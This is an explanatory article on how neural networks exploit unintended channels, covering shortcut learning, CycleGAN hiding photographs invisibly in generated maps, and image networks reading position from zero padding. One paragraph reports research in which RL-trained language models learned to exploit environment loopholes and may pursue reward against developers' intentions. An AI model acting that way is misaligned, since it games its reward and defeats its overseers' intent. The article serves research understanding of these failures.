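# How neural networks exploit noise, padding and other unintended channels

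## What an unintended channel is and why training finds it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that the network does well on some task. The task's designers usually have a particular way of solving it in mind. For instance, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays should base its answer on the lungs. But training rewards the result, not how the network reaches it. When an incidental part of the set-up also leads to a good result, networks often come to depend on it. Examples include random noise, the border of an image and a file left over from an earlier test. Researchers have documented this in image translators, vision models, language models and coding agents, and engineers had seen it earlier in systems that were not neural networks.

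### The evolved radio

In 2002 Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate. The target was 25 kHz, using ten transistors and none of the capacitors that normally set the timing. Nobody designed the wiring. A genetic algorithm proposed wirings, a computer set each one up on a board of programmable switches, instruments measured the output for about two milliseconds, and the wirings that scored best became parents of the next generation. For outputs above 60 Hz the score was

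a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the amplitude of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies among 20 samples, and k a constant. Below 60 Hz the score was simply a. The amplitude term was there for a practical reason. Transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, so a search that rewarded only oscillation had nothing to build on, and Layzell decided to reward any strong output, even noise.

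Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1% of the target. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, and on an oscilloscope their output was a weak signal of rapidly changing frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the same laboratory, and that the signals stayed steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The printed tracks of the circuit board, connected to an open switch of very high impedance, served as the aerial. In many of these circuits the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board, which fits that explanation.

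Other circuits depended on the equipment around them. Some stopped working when the experimenters unplugged the oscilloscope, because its internal resistance had been giving the current a path to ground. Others oscillated correctly until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

In what follows, the *intended mechanism* is the way of solving a task that the designer had in mind when setting the objective, such as transistors wired to oscillate. An *unintended channel* is any route that carries information, computation or randomness to the output without the designer having meant it to, such as the radio waves entering through the board. (Security researchers speak of a side channel when a system leaks information by such a route.) A *shortcut* is a solution that scores well in training by using an unintended channel or an accidental regularity, as the amplifier did. A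 result that depends on an unintended channel can still be real. The circuits that were sensitive to the soldering iron did oscillate, but only under conditions that nobody had thought to control.

An incidental input can supply quite different things:

- a carrier for a message, when one part of a system writes information into it and another part reads it back, as with a network that hid a photograph inside a map;
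- a clue to the answer, as when a marker on an X-ray gives away which hospital took it;
- room for computation, as when a language model works on a question while it processes a row of meaningless dots;
- a source of randomness, when a network that always gives the same output for the same input needs something that varies.

The radio waves come nearest to a clue, since the laboratory air already held a signal of roughly the kind that scored well.

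### How networks are trained

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than by breeding, but they also depend on a score. This score, called the *loss*, measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, makes all of those changes, and repeats the process with new examples, often millions of times.

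In some systems, a second network scores the first one's output. A generative adversarial network consists of a *generator*, which produces images or other data, and a *discriminator*, which learns to distinguish the generator's output from real examples. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator classifies its output as real. Many generators also take random noise as an input so that one network can produce many different images.

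Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Sampling* means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A setting called *temperature* controls how spread out the probabilities are. At a low temperature, sampling nearly always picks the most likely token.

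Developers often then train the model further by reinforcement learning, where there is no desired output to compare against. The model produces a complete attempt, called a *rollout*, and a program, a person or another model gives it a reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same prompt several times. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

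### Why training finds shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the general idea its usual form. It argued that many failures known under separate names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, are one phenomenon. It gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and position. The network learned position, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the arrangement changed.

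Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data of the same kind, but fails on data that differ systematically. The intended rule works on all three. The designer wants the network to use shape, but gradient descent has access only to the data and the loss, and neither favours shape over position. *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the argument that three of the same researchers wrote for The Gradient, concludes that there is no reason to expect the network to favour shape.

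Training often ends in a shortcut largely because the shortcut lowers the loss sooner than the intended rule does. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) now give a proof for a simple case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is made of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct label depends on whether the first two differ. The third number is the shortcut, and it agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the training examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has to combine the first two numbers because neither predicts the label on its own, but it can use the third by itself.

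Early in training, the weight on the shortcut grows exponentially. The weights for the true rule can also compound, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. Once the network classifies the typical examples correctly and with confidence, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the growth of the true rule nearly stops. As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees. This happens even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

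The theorem requires λ to shrink as d grows, so it covers only shortcuts that are almost always right. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a shortcut that failed more often, the network eventually learned the true rule but also kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

Reinforcement learning has a counterpart to this, and Soubki and colleagues derive it exactly. Let s measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes that output's probability. The change in the average level of the trait is then

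Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

which is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can read off the output, such as agreement with a hint, Δs is zero and only the covariance is left. So a trait spreads whenever the outputs that show it gain probability, whether or not the reward mentions it.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint about what another person had suggested. The reward depended only on correctness. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. When they were right 25% or 10% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect. With four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, so the model came to rely on hints only where they carried information. Presumably copying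 a letter is also easier for a model of this size than working out (36 + 22) × 6. The equation can be used to attribute a change to selection after the fact, but not to predict which traits will come to accompany reward.

### What has changed since 2020

Geirhos and colleagues wrote that networks always learn the easiest solution, and that what counts as easy depends on the architecture, data, loss and optimiser. That is hard to test, because one can call any rule easy once a network has learned it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues made ease measurable by separating how *predictive* a feature is (how often it indicates the right label) from how *available* it is (how easily a network can extract it). They built datasets with two features and varied both properties. When the intended feature was right 90% of the time and a shortcut was right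 only 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong in the input, networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce it, and more depth made it worse. In images, making the less reliable object larger had the same effect. Availability also fits a result in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), where networks trained on coloured digits relied early on colour, the feature that accounted for most of the variation in the raw pixels.

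The amount of data matters too, and in both directions. Geirhos and colleagues had observed that shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The cost of a rule p is then

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of examples and D(p) the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's errors cost. With few examples the first term dominates and a crude rule wins. With many, accuracy wins at almost any complexity. Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. In one set of runs the networks started out relying on the digit's colour and switched to its shape as N grew. In another, the images also carried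 a faint code in the rightmost column of pixels, drawn from a bank of arbitrary patterns, and with enough data the networks dropped shape in favour of the code. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The digits were an artificial test with neatly separable features, but the second set of runs matters a good deal for unintended channels. It means that a channel is not safe from discovery merely because it is complicated and hard to read. It may only take more data.

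One of the best-known examples in the 2020 account has not held up well. Geirhos and colleagues cited evidence that image networks classify by texture, so that they label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The evidence came from pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% when they scrambled small-scale shape, compared with 76% for people. The general argument does not depend on this example, but the example shows how easily researchers can misidentify the feature a network relies on, even after noticing that something is wrong.

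A network can also learn a feature without using it in its predictions. In a test from 2020, each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either was enough to give the label, but every network's predictions depended on the digit alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to this test and finds that the strongest components inside the trained networks do respond to the photograph, the harder of the two features.

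How much a network relies on a shortcut also depends on the training objective. An ordinary classifier can stop improving once a few features separate the classes. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, instead trained networks to model the whole input for each class, then chose the class under which a given input was most probable. On a bird dataset where the background usually matches the species, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% under standard training. On a set of online comments, the gain was smaller, from 53.3% to 61.4%, and overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. The image classifiers they compared also differed in architecture, so the objective may not explain the whole gain on the bird images.

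It is fair to say that the network that sorted stars from moons had no representation of what its designer wanted, but a large language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people want and may well be able to state the purpose of its task. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in four environments with built-in loopholes often learned to use them without being instructed to. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) group such behaviour with that of the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals, as cases of right outputs for the wrong reasons. According to Apollo Research, a safety research group that did the work with OpenAI, their results indicate that reinforcement learning can make models seek reward more as training goes on, to the point where they may act against their developers' intentions if they believe that doing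 so will earn reward. Even when such a model has information about what its designer meant, its reward still does not depend on that intention.

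## CycleGAN: a photograph hidden inside a map

Image-to-image translation means turning one kind of picture into another while keeping its content, for instance turning an aerial photograph into a street map of the same place. Training a network to do this is easiest with matching pairs, but these are often scarce. CycleGAN, a method from 2017, needs only a collection of photographs and a collection of maps, which don't have to be paired. That year, researchers found that it stores details of the photograph invisibly in the map, although nobody had trained it to. The method is still widely used, and *An Example for Domain Adaptation Using CycleGAN* (2026), which applies it to microscope images of tissue, calls it the most common choice when there are no pairs.

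### Two generators and a loss that no plain map can satisfy

CycleGAN trains two generators together. F turns a photograph x into a map Fx, and G turns a map y into a photograph Gy. Photographs and maps each have their own discriminator. On their own, the discriminators would only push F towards producing some realistic map, perhaps of a different town. The *cycle loss* is there to tie the map to the photograph:

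||GFx − x|| + ||FGy − y||

GFx is the photograph after a round trip through the map, and the bars stand for the total pixel-by-pixel difference between two images. The loss is zero only if both round trips return the original exactly. This was meant to make F draw the roads, parks and buildings of x into the map, because G would have nothing else to work from.

Now take a white roof with a pattern of black dots. A street map shows the building as plain grey, and it would show the same grey if the roof were red or if a tree stood in another corner of the garden. If F gives two photographs x₁ and x₂ the same map m, G can return only one image for both, and by the triangle inequality

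||Gm − x₁|| + ||Gm − x₂|| ≥ ||x₁ − x₂||

So the loss cannot reach zero, however good G is. When many photographs fit one map, G minimises the loss by giving each pixel the median of its values across those photographs, which would produce a roof of intermediate colour with no dots. The loss can fall further only if Fx₁ and Fx₂ differ. The discriminator penalises differences that make a map look unrealistic, so the differences have to be too faint for it to detect.

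### The signal in the map

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it photographs that were not in the training set. The reconstructions GFx were nearly identical to the originals. In one of them, the dots on a white roof reappeared in exactly the right pattern, although the map showed solid grey there. G could not have memorised this photograph, so the map must have carried the information about the dots. When Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast, fine texture appeared in parts of the generated map that had looked empty. This effect is still called steganography, after the practice of concealing a message in something innocuous, though no intention to conceal is needed to explain it.

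To study the signal, the researchers added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much G's output changed, averaged over 50 photographs. The change was close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, which is too little to notice by eye. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly over a few pixels had little effect, so most of the information must lie in small differences between neighbouring pixels.

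The code also depends on the exact position of those pixels. Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric GAN for Unpaired Image-to-image Translation*, worked with street photographs and label maps, in which the colour of each pixel shows what kind of object it belongs to. Trimming a generated label map from 128 × 128 pixels to 125 × 125, or enlarging it to 130 × 130, spoiled the reconstruction. They also found that the generator that made photographs did much worse on real label maps than on generated ones, even when the two looked alike. A nearly perfect round trip therefore gives little idea of how well the generator will do on real maps.

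Chu and colleagues next tried editing the message. They pasted a tree onto a grass field in the photograph, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. Call these changes Δ′ and Δ″. When they added both to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artefacts. For small changes, then, G is roughly linear:

G(Fx + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ GFx + dG Δ′ + dG Δ″

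where dG is the derivative of G at the original map. Each change spread far beyond the spot where the tree stood, although G still drew the tree after they had masked the distant pixels. Added to the map of a different place, Δ′ did not reliably produce a tree and sometimes produced artefacts. So there seems to be no fixed pattern that means "tree", and what a pattern does depends on the map around it.

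### Training as a cooperative attack

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a network gives a wrong output. Chu and colleagues showed that G is extremely open to this. They chose a target photograph x\* and an unrelated map y₀, and used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of the map, starting from y₀, until

||Gy − x\*||

was as small as possible. The finished map was visually indistinguishable from y₀, but G turned it into the target photograph. Virtually any starting map would do.

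The first half of the cycle loss, ||GFx − x||, is the same expression with Fx in place of y. In the attack, gradient descent searches for one map that makes G produce one photograph, while in training it adjusts F until F produces such a map for every photograph. Training also changes G, which an ordinary attacker cannot do, and makes it more responsive to faint signals. Chu and colleagues describe this as G cooperating in the attack, and report as evidence that the alteration needed for a convincing crafted map became smaller as training went on. Their explanation is persuasive because it accounts for both the faintness of the signal and the fragility of G without assuming anything beyond the loss.

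Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, suggest that catching the hidden signal is too hard for the discriminator because it never sees a real map and a generated map of the same place.

They also found signs of a hidden signal in a task that doesn't require one. They trained a CycleGAN to replace one computer-animated actor with another in the same pose, with the same background and lighting. This translation doesn't have to lose any information, but the round trip was still very sensitive to faint noise, scoring 6.5 on their sensitivity measure compared with 1.1 for a version trained with noise. Sensitivity is only indirect evidence of a hidden signal, but the noise-trained version also translated more accurately, with a mean squared error of 22.2 compared with 32.5. A CycleGAN seems to need a hidden signal to reach a low loss when one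 kind of image contains information that the other lacks, but training may also produce one because it is easier to learn than the intended translation.

### How much a faint signal can carry

It may seem implausible that an invisible signal could hold most of a photograph. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers. Suppose that F can raise each number by one brightness level, lower it by one or leave it alone. Three options amount to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, so the whole image has room for

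196,608 × 1.585 ≈ 311,600 bits

or about 39 kilobytes. That is a fifth of the uncompressed photograph, and photographs compress well. A good JPEG of this size would fit.

Noise reduces the capacity by less than one might expect. According to Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise, each number can carry up to

½ · log₂(1 + S/N) bits

where S is the average power of the signal and N that of the noise. If they are equally strong, this comes to half a bit per number, or about 98,300 bits for the image. Even if the noise has ten times the amplitude of the signal, so that S/N is 1/100, about 1,400 bits remain. This is far too little for a photograph, but it could record the colours of several dozen roofs. F could also learn to use a stronger signal, as long as the discriminator does not detect it.

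The formula gives an upper limit that only ideal codes approach, and a convolutional network will probably stay well below it. This limit is consistent with the finding that three levels of noise ruined the reconstruction, because Chu and colleagues trained their network without noise, so nothing in training favoured a code that could survive it. When noise is present during training, gradient descent can find a more robust code.

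*Your Secrets Are Showing* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 steganography networks, each trained to hide one image in another, and its results give an idea of what is achievable. One network, HiNet, typically changed the visible image by only about 1.3 brightness levels, a figure calculated from its reported signal-to-noise ratio of 46 decibels. Most of the 11 put the hidden image mainly into medium and fine detail, much as CycleGAN does.

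Liu and colleagues also found that HiNet's decoder could partly recover the images hidden by the other ten networks, without any training on those networks' images. They gave the blurry results to a vision model, which tried to pick the original from a gallery. On one dataset, its first choice was right 65% of the time for the most readable network and less than 1% of the time for the least readable. Separately trained networks evidently learn overlapping codes, so a ready-made decoder might detect hidden signals in image translators. Liu and colleagues did not try this on CycleGAN, and it might not work there, given that the tree failed to appear on a different map.

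### Disturbing the signal

The obvious remedy is to damage the map before G receives it. Bashkirova and colleagues did this by adding Gaussian noise of roughly eight brightness levels during training. Their alternative was a "guess" discriminator, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction and has to identify the fake. To estimate how much information was still getting through, they replaced each colour in a generated label map with the nearest colour from the official palette, which removes faint deviations, and measured how much the reconstruction error rose.

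On frames from a driving game, the rise was 27.4 for plain CycleGAN, 9.2 with noise and 11.4 with the guess discriminator. On aerial photographs and maps, the figures were 21.8, 12.3 and 7.5. Both remedies therefore reduced the hidden signal considerably but did not eliminate it, as expected from the capacity calculation. For example, CycleGAN with the guess discriminator still passed on road markings that did not appear in its label maps.

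The translation itself improved much less. On the driving frames, the overlap between predicted and correct labels (1 would be perfect) rose from 0.157 to 0.167 with noise and 0.169 with the guess discriminator, about half the 0.337 reached by a network trained on matching pairs. These small gains are hard to attribute to the remedies, because Bashkirova and colleagues also gave the cycle loss a lower weight in those runs.

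*Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection* (Löhdefink and Fingscheidt, 2022) reports a larger gain. One network learned from labelled street scenes to give every pixel a score for each of 20 classes, and a second network had to reconstruct the photograph from those scores. When the scores were left unchanged, the average overlap between the predicted and correct labels was 39.4%. Rounding every score to one of four values before the reconstruction raised the overlap to 45.1%, whereas Gaussian noise of the same strength gave 38.9%. Rounding to only two values made training collapse, and the overlap fell to 7.7%.

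Löhdefink and Fingscheidt conclude that rounding kept the hidden signal out, but their reconstructions give reason to doubt this. They were almost as accurate with four-value rounding (25.30 decibels) as with no disturbance (25.37 decibels). With four possible values for each of 20 scores, a pixel can still carry 40 bits, and a pixel of the original photograph has only 24. The segmentation did improve, but perhaps for another reason. With Gaussian noise, the overlap varied between 38.7% and 42.1% across nine noise strengths with no clear trend, so differences of one or two percentage points may well be chance.

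The hidden signal can make generated images bad training data. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, wanted to train a network to find cell nuclei without labelling microscope images by hand. They drew masks, with ellipses marking the nuclei, and used a CycleGAN to turn them into realistic microscope images. In one extreme case, the generated image showed only one nucleus, but the generator that turns images back into masks recovered the full mask almost perfectly. A network trained on such pairs of images and masks learns from labels for nuclei that the images don't show.

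Their remedy uses the discrete cosine transform, which also underlies JPEG, to split an image into coarse and fine patterns, and then sets the finest half to zero. They applied this filter only when computing the cycle loss, so the discriminators still received unfiltered images. To compare it with Gaussian noise and a ready-made denoising network, they trained a nucleus detector on the output of each CycleGAN and tested it on real images. The table gives the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of nuclei it finds. A detection must overlap the true nucleus by 50% under the loose criterion and by 75% under the strict one. Each figure is an average of three runs, in per cent.

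| Method | Varied nuclei, loose | Varied nuclei, strict | Uniform nuclei, loose | Uniform nuclei, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CycleGAN | 68.6 ± 4 | 43.3 ± 4 | 92.1 ± 4 | 77.3 ± 13 |
| Low-pass filter | 74.0 ± 1 | 67.4 ± 1 | 94.1 ± 1 | 85.7 ± 9 |
| Denoising network | 74.7 ± 2 | 62.4 ± 7 | 90.3 ± 2 | 82.6 ± 10 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.3 ± 37 | 44.5 ± 36 | 79.1 ± 28 | 61.1 ± 52 |

The filter did best overall, and its advantage was clearest on the varied nuclei under the strict criterion. With Gaussian noise, the results varied so much across the three runs that at least one probably failed, which Utz and colleagues attribute to less stable training. When training succeeded, the noise seemed to remove the hidden signal.

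Even with the filter, the generated images did not match the masks that Utz and colleagues had drawn. But the mask recovered from an image now described the nuclei visible in it, and they used these recovered masks as labels. This would not help someone who needs the image to follow the original mask. The filter also works only if the signal is in fine detail. Coarser patterns pass through it and could in principle carry a message too, though a more visible one.

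### Giving the missing information its own place

Chu and colleagues had instead suggested giving the map a fourth channel besides red, green and blue. F could store the roof's colour there and would have less need to alter the visible map.

Adding a random input does not by itself have this effect. In *Augmented CycleGAN*, Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2018) trained a model to translate between line drawings and photographs of shoes, with a random vector as an extra input to each generator. Given a drawing from the dataset, the model produced shoes in different colours for different random vectors. Given a drawing it had made from a photograph, it produced the same shoe for every random vector, in the colour of the original, because the drawing still carried that colour.

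Almahairi and colleagues' own model adds a network called an encoder, which compares the photograph with the drawing and computes a short code for what the drawing leaves out. The generator then receives both the code and the drawing. When they added noise to the drawings, this model's reconstructions degraded less, which suggests that at least some of the information had moved into the code. Li and colleagues used a similar code for street scenes, but only for turning label maps into photographs, the direction in which information is missing. The share of pixels that their system labelled correctly rose from 58.4% to 74.9%, a much larger improvement than Bashkirova and colleagues obtained with noise, though on different data. Cropping and resizing still blurred the reconstructions, but less than before.

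*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines a separate route with noise to solve a related problem. Maps contain place names, which aerial photographs do not show. Because the discriminator has learned that real maps have names, a generator tends to invent some. In medical images, it may invent tumours. When translating a map into a photograph and back, StegoGAN divides the network's internal representation of the map into a part that has a counterpart in photographs and a part that does not. Only the first part goes into the generated photograph. The second goes directly to the generator that restores the map, and faint noise on the photograph discourages hidden signals there. During training, the generator that turns photographs into maps also receives place-name information extracted from real maps, so it does not have to invent names. After training, it works without this information.

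On French aerial photographs, 57.6% of map pixels were within five brightness levels of the true value with CycleGAN, compared with 74.8% with StegoGAN. For brain scans, Wu and colleagues trained on a target set in which 60% of the scans showed tumours, then translated scans of healthy brains. An automatic detector's false-positive rate for tumours was 22.7% with CycleGAN and 4.2% with StegoGAN.

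StegoGAN's separate route for map content that has no counterpart in the photographs can also become a shortcut, so its loss includes a penalty that keeps the amount of this content small. When Wu and colleagues removed the penalty, the network could send everything by that route, and the generated maps became much worse. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of statistical distance from real maps, rose from 77 to 271. The right strength for the penalty is partly a matter of judgement, since any two sets of images differ in some respect. When the network separated the content at certain layers, it treated rivers and main roads as having no counterpart in photographs.

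Another option is to drop the cycle loss. Contrastive Unpaired Translation (CUT) instead compares corresponding patches of the input and output, so no generator has to restore the original and hiding a copy of it gains nothing. *An Example for Domain Adaptation Using CycleGAN* reports that CUT invents fewer details than CycleGAN in many cases. In the brain-scan test by Wu and colleagues, however, the discriminator still rewarded images that resembled a set full of tumours, and CUT's false-positive rate was 23.0%, about the same as CycleGAN's.

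## Image networks that read position from padding, noise inputs and the pixel grid

In CycleGAN, one network writes a signal and another reads it. An image network can also pick up information that no other network put there. Ordinary image processing leaves traces of each pixel's position in the zeros that software adds around the image, the random noise that some networks receive as input, and the pixel grid itself. Designers mostly want image networks to treat all locations alike, but trained networks often depend on location, which sometimes ruins the result and sometimes improves it.

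### How a border of zeros gives away position

A *convolution* slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over an image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The weights are the same everywhere, so the output should depend only on the pixels under the filter, not on the filter's position. If a cat moves ten pixels to the right, the filter's response to it also moves ten pixels to the right. This property is called *translation equivariance*, and it means the network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each part of the image. Many classifiers then take the average or maximum of each filter's output over the whole image, which should remove any remaining information about location.

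A 3 × 3 filter cannot be centred on a pixel at the edge of an image, because some of the pixel's neighbours are missing. Each layer would therefore trim one pixel from each side. Designers usually prevent this with *zero padding*, a ring of zeros added around the image before each convolution. The zeros are only meant to preserve the image's size, but they also make the edge different from the middle.

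Take a row of eight ones, in which nothing distinguishes one cell from another, and the filter [1, 1, 1], which adds each cell to its two neighbours. With a zero at each end, the output is

2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2

The end cells are lower because one of their neighbours was a zero. A second layer with the same filter and new zeros gives

5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5

Now the second cell from each end also differs from the middle. The border's effect spreads one cell further inward with each layer. After a third layer, the values are 13, 22, 26, 27, 27, 26, 22 and 13, so each cell's value shows exactly how far it is from the nearest end.

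It doesn't show which end, because the filter is symmetrical. The filter [1, 1, 0], which adds each cell to its left neighbour only, does not have this limitation. After seven layers the row is

1, 8, 29, 64, 99, 120, 127, 128

Every cell now has its own number, although the input was blank.

In real networks the border's influence spreads inwards faster than this, because many networks halve the resolution several times, and after each halving a step covers twice as many of the original pixels. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, measured how far this influence spreads. They put a small photograph in the top left or bottom right corner of a black square, surrounded the square with a black margin and trained networks to identify the corner. ResNet-18, a medium-sized image classifier, could still do this with a margin of 128 pixels. Photographs for such classifiers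 usually measure 224 × 224 pixels, so every pixel is within 112 pixels of the border.

Without a margin, a single layer with one 5 × 5 filter was enough to separate the two corners perfectly, even though the network kept only the maximum of the filter's output. In one dimension, for example, a filter might copy every value one cell to the left. A bright cell at the right end of the row then stays in the row, so the maximum is 1, while a bright cell at the left end is shifted out, so the maximum is 0.

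### Reading position out of frozen networks

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether ordinary classifiers pick up position without being trained to. They used VGG16 and ResNet-152, which had been trained to name the main object in a photograph. They froze both networks and trained a small readout, a single 3 × 3 convolution without padding, on their internal values. The readout had to produce the same picture for every photograph, such as a ramp from dark on the left to bright on the right, or a bright spot in the centre. Because the picture has nothing to do with the photograph, the readout can produce it only if the internal values contain position. As a control, they trained the same readout directly on the photographs.

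The table gives the rank correlation between the drawn and the correct picture, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

| Input to the readout | Ramp, photographs | Ramp, black image | Ramp, white image | Spot, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| VGG16 | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.873 | 0.814 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.933 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.936 |

The blank images matter most because they contain no cues to position, such as the sky and ground in a photograph. The position must therefore have come from the network's own processing. In VGG16, the ramp was barely readable from the first of five blocks of layers (0.101) and much clearer from the last (0.657), as one would expect if the border's influence spreads further inward with each layer. The last block also has more filters, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

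When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16, the correlation fell from 0.742 to 0.381 for the ramp and from 0.814 to 0.359 for the spot. This test is confounded because the network had learned its weights with padding, so removing it disturbs everything else the network computes. In a cleaner test, adding one ring of zeros to the readout that worked directly on photographs raised its correlation for the ramp from 0.012 to 0.274, and adding two rings raised it to 0.397.

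They also trained VGG16 from scratch on tasks in which location should help, including segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a kind of object. The overlap between predicted and correct labels was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without. But removing padding also shrinks the network's internal maps, which could also lower the overlap. In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues had a similar network segment small pictures on a white background. Removing the padding cut the overlap from 58.6% to 9.6%, and stretching the internal maps back to their usual size raised it to 49.2%. Most of the loss in that test therefore came from lower resolution, and the same may be true of the earlier test.

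The averaging at the end of a classifier does not remove position either. For *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues placed small photographs on a 7 × 7 grid and trained a network to name the cell from the averages alone, which it did with 100% accuracy. Each average belongs to a *channel*, the output of one filter, and a channel that responds only in the top left corner has a high average when the object is there. Shuffling the channels before the final layer cut the accuracy to 21.4%. When the task was to name the object, shuffling reduced accuracy only from 82.1% to 69.9%.

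Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, repeated the readout on five separately trained copies of each network. For ResNet-50 with zero padding, the correlation averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.20, which is larger than the differences between most kinds of padding. The readout can therefore show that position information is present, but it is a poor way to decide which padding reveals the most. This weakens a ranking in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, which put zero padding well ahead of padding that mirrors or repeats the pixels at the edge.

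Lin and colleagues proposed another measure. They cut pieces out of large satellite images and ran each piece through a network twice, once with its real surroundings and once with padding. The average difference between the two sets of internal values measures what the padding contributes. In VGG-19 with zero padding, training raised this difference from 0.07 to 1.23 times the normal variation of the values. They also tried padding with random numbers that roughly matched the nearby pixels, to avoid giving the network a fixed pattern, but the difference still rose from 0.00 to 1.24. In most of the networks, much of the increase came within the first ten passes through the training data.

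They conclude that networks build a position signal almost regardless of the padding. The result for random padding is less conclusive than it looks, because the measure averages absolute differences. These do not cancel out, so the measure would also register random disturbance near the border that is useless for finding position.

### When location decides the answer

A network may encode position without using it. Kayhan and van Gemert therefore built a task in which a network could use location as a shortcut. Each image showed a red and a green block on a black background, and the network had to say which was on the left. In training, pairs with red on the left were always in the upper half of the image, and pairs with green on the left were always in the lower half. One test set kept this arrangement and another swapped the halves. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

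| Treatment of the border | Same arrangement | Swapped arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Zero padding | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Circular padding | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Full convolution | 89.7 | 89.7 |

With zero padding, the network relied almost entirely on height. Removing the padding made the problem worse. Without padding, a 3 × 3 filter covers a corner pixel at only one position but a central pixel at nine, so the edge is still treated differently from the middle. Circular padding fills the gap with pixels from the opposite side of the image. This treats every location the same, but it also makes blocks at opposite edges neighbours, which probably explains the lower accuracy. Full convolution adds enough zeros for every weight of the filter to pass over every pixel.

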